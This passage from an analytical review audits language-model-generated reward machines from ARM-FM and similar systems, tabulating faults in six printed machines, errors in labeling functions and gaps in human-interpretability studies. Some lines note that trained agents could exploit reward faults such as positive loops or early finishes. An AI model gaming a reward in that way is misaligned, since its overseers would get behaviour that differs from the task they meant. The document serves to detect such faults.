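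Eureka also trains a policy on every candidate, a test that ARM-FM's critic lacks. The made-up DoorKey function would probably get a low score, because an agent that had learned it well would seldom reach the goal, and the search would select another candidate. The 2026 review calls this evidence behavioural validity and distinguishes it from structural assurance, which covers provable properties such as the absence of illegal transitions. A machine can pass every structural check and still describe the wrong task, and a policy that scores well during the search can exploit a fault after longer training. Someone also has to write a correct fitness function for the behavioural test.

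### The six printed machines

This table shows the results of the mechanical checks on the machines in the appendix of *ARM-FM*. A competing pair is two events that lead from the same state to different next states or different rewards. The last column counts labeling functions that no transition uses.

| Machine | Undeclared states | Rewards without a transition | Competing pairs | Loop with positive total | Unused functions |
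|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0 | 3 | no | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| Craftium | 1 | 3 | 0 | no | not printed |
| Meta-World | 0 | 0 | 6 | yes | not printed |

No machine has an unreachable state, provided that Craftium's undeclared state counts as a state.

The Craftium machine fails two checks. State u4 is undeclared, and the rewards for stone, iron and the diamond are all attached to the move that only wood triggers. Adding u4 to the list of states and correcting the state names in three lines would fix both faults, which is as easy a repair as one would expect from Creus Castanyer and colleagues' claim.

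Since the agent learned the whole sequence despite the wrong state names, the training program may have looked up rewards by event name alone. It would then have given all four rewards as intended, and nobody would have noticed the mistakes. Or someone may have introduced the mistakes while copying the machine into the paper. In either case, the machine that a reader can audit differs from the one that produced the results, so an audit is only useful if it covers the file that the training program loads.

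The UnlockToUnlock machine passes the checks for states, rewards and loops, but it finishes too early. Two competing events, `entered_goal_room` and `got_ball`, both lead to the final state but give different rewards. A program can detect this pair, and a person who knows that the ball is inside the room can see that the agent will normally trigger the smaller reward first. Replaying one correct solution in the simulator would also reveal the fault, because the machine would finish before the environment did.

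None of the checks would catch the error in the labeling function for that room, which tests only whether the column number is below five. If the goal room were on the right, the function would probably stay false as the agent walked in, and the machine would then give the full reward of 1 for the ball. The faulty function would hide the early finish, so correcting either fault alone could be misleading.

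In KeyCorridor, the unused function is `reached_goal`. The critic's instructions for labeling code prohibit extra functions, but the critic missed this one. Comparing two lists of names would have caught it. The leftover function also points to the machine's real problem, which is that it finishes too early, at the red door.

Five of the six competing pairs in the MiniGrid machines are false alarms. Four of them combine opening or unlocking a door with losing the key. These events can't coincide while the machine is in that state, because the agent must be holding the key to unlock the door. The fifth, in KeyCorridor, would require the agent to stand in a purple and a red doorway at once. Only the remaining pair, which involves the room and the ball, could be a real conflict.

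The six pairs in Meta-World are harder to dismiss because the paper doesn't include the labeling code. An object that has reached its goal is presumably also near it, so `success` and `object_near_goal` can probably be true together. The agent gets 1.5 if the machine takes `success` first, but 0.8 and then 1.5 if it takes `object_near_goal` first and `success` on the next step. The training algorithm takes one event per step, but the paper doesn't give the rule for choosing one when several are true.

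A program of perhaps a hundred lines could find Craftium's faults and the Meta-World loop and flag the early finishes in UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor, which supports the claim that machines are easy to audit. But Creus Castanyer and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026 with these faults in it, and the March 2026 version still contains them. The critic's instructions cover format, loops and the order of states. The researchers describe Craftium's machine as free of cycles and state that all their machines satisfy the loop condition. Reviewers may never have read the appendix. People evidently don't inspect a machine just because they can, especially when the agent seems to be learning.

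The Meta-World machine also qualifies the claim that reward machines are easy to modify. A person changed its reward values after a first version failed, and the revised machine still has a loop with a positive total. Changing a reward takes a few seconds, but it also changes the total around every loop that contains that transition, so someone has to repeat the check after each edit.

### Labeling functions are code too

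Each event in a machine is only a name, and a labeling function defines what it means. In the four MiniGrid listings, the transitions and rewards take up 64 lines and the labeling functions about 120 lines of Python, so nearly two thirds of what an auditor has to read is ordinary generated code.

The names can also mislead. An auditor who reads only the machine would probably misunderstand these events:

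- `opened_red_door` in KeyCorridor is true only while the agent stands in the open red doorway. Opening the door from the next cell doesn't count.
- `lost_y_key` in UnlockToUnlock is true whenever the agent isn't carrying the yellow key, including before it has found the key.
- `door_unlocked` in BlockedUnlockPickup is true if any door in the grid is unlocked, not just the one that the ball blocks.

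None of these is harmful in its own machine, but each could be if someone reused the function elsewhere. The colours are also hard-coded. UnlockToUnlock's functions check for a yellow key and a red key, so the machine would never leave its first state in a level with blue and green keys.

The 2026 review regards errors that reward the wrong physical quantity without crashing the program as the most dangerous ones in reward code. Its examples include misreading an axis and treating a local observation as the global state. The column test makes the same kind of error if the room is ever somewhere else. Writing a machine doesn't prevent this, so part of the auditing only moves from the reward function to the labeling functions.

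Detecting events in separate labeling functions does make that code easier to check. Each function checks one yes-or-no condition in the current situation, without weights or memory, so a programmer can test it on a few situations where the answer is known. For example, placing the agent in column 3 of a room that isn't the goal room would expose the error in the column test. A wrong labeling function can trigger only transitions that the machine already contains. A typical Eureka-style reward function, by contrast, combines the code that detects progress and the weights on that progress in one sum, and changing a weight alters the reward at every step where its component is active.

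How often people have to audit the labeling functions depends on who writes them. ARM-FM generates new ones for each task, so its 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks came with 1,000 separate sets of labeling code. XLand-MiniGrid builds its goals from 14 types, such as "the agent holds object a" or "a and b are on neighbouring tiles". One function for each type, with the objects as inputs, could probably detect most of the events in all 1,000 tasks, and people would have to audit these functions only once. The language model would then write only the machine, which a program can check well. The 2026 review recommends a similar division of labour, in which the model proposes the meaning of a task in a restricted format and trusted software connects it to the environment's variables.

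Nobody can audit RM-VLM's detector by reading it, because the detector is a vision-language model or a neural network trained on that model's answers. Parac and colleagues can still measure its errors against true labels, which is how they discovered its trouble with open windows, but this requires labelled examples for every event. Their machines remain as easy to check as any others. Auditing the whole system would therefore mean checking the machine mechanically and testing the detector statistically.

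### Studies of people reading rewards

The claim that machines are interpretable is about how well people understand them, so it should be tested by giving people machines and reward code and counting the mistakes they find in each. A brief search found no study that does this with generated machines and generated reward code.

Researchers have studied how well people understand reward functions in other forms. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes several experiments:

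- One tested whether people could tell the best plan from a merely acceptable one after receiving an explanation.
- Another asked people to rate how helpful, sociable and intelligent a robot seemed when it explained its reward function.
- A third used a simple strategy game and compared saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that influenced a decision, with bars that split the reward into components. The researchers measured how accurately people predicted the agent's next actions and asked them to describe its strategy.

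The 2021 paper found no experiment that compared a broad set of explanation techniques across several domains, and no comprehensive way to measure how well a person understands a reward. According to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), Sanneman and Shah tested how well simple explanations of linear reward functions work and how much mental effort they take. Linear reward functions are weighted sums of features, similar to the layout specified in *RDA*'s prompt for Eureka, so these results are more relevant to reward code than to automata.

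None of these tasks involves auditing a reward. Predicting what an agent will do next shows that a person understands the reward in ordinary situations, but the faults in UnlockToUnlock and Meta-World appear only when someone considers what a clever agent could do. Ratings of a robot's helpfulness are even less relevant to auditing.

A suitable experiment would take tasks that have both a machine and a reward function, plant known faults in each, and record how many faults people find, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. People auditing either format would need to see all the code, including the labeling functions, or the machines would have an unfair advantage. Some participants should also see the output of the mechanical checks, because auditing with a checker is the fairest test of the format's benefits.

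Machine size would matter too. The machines in the appendix of *ARM-FM* have at most six states, and a person can read one in a few minutes. The nine-state machine for a locked drawer and a locked window has at least 24 transitions, and the automata that Abate and colleagues compile from logical formulas average more than 1,000 states. Nobody could audit automata that large by reading them, although the mechanical checks would still work.
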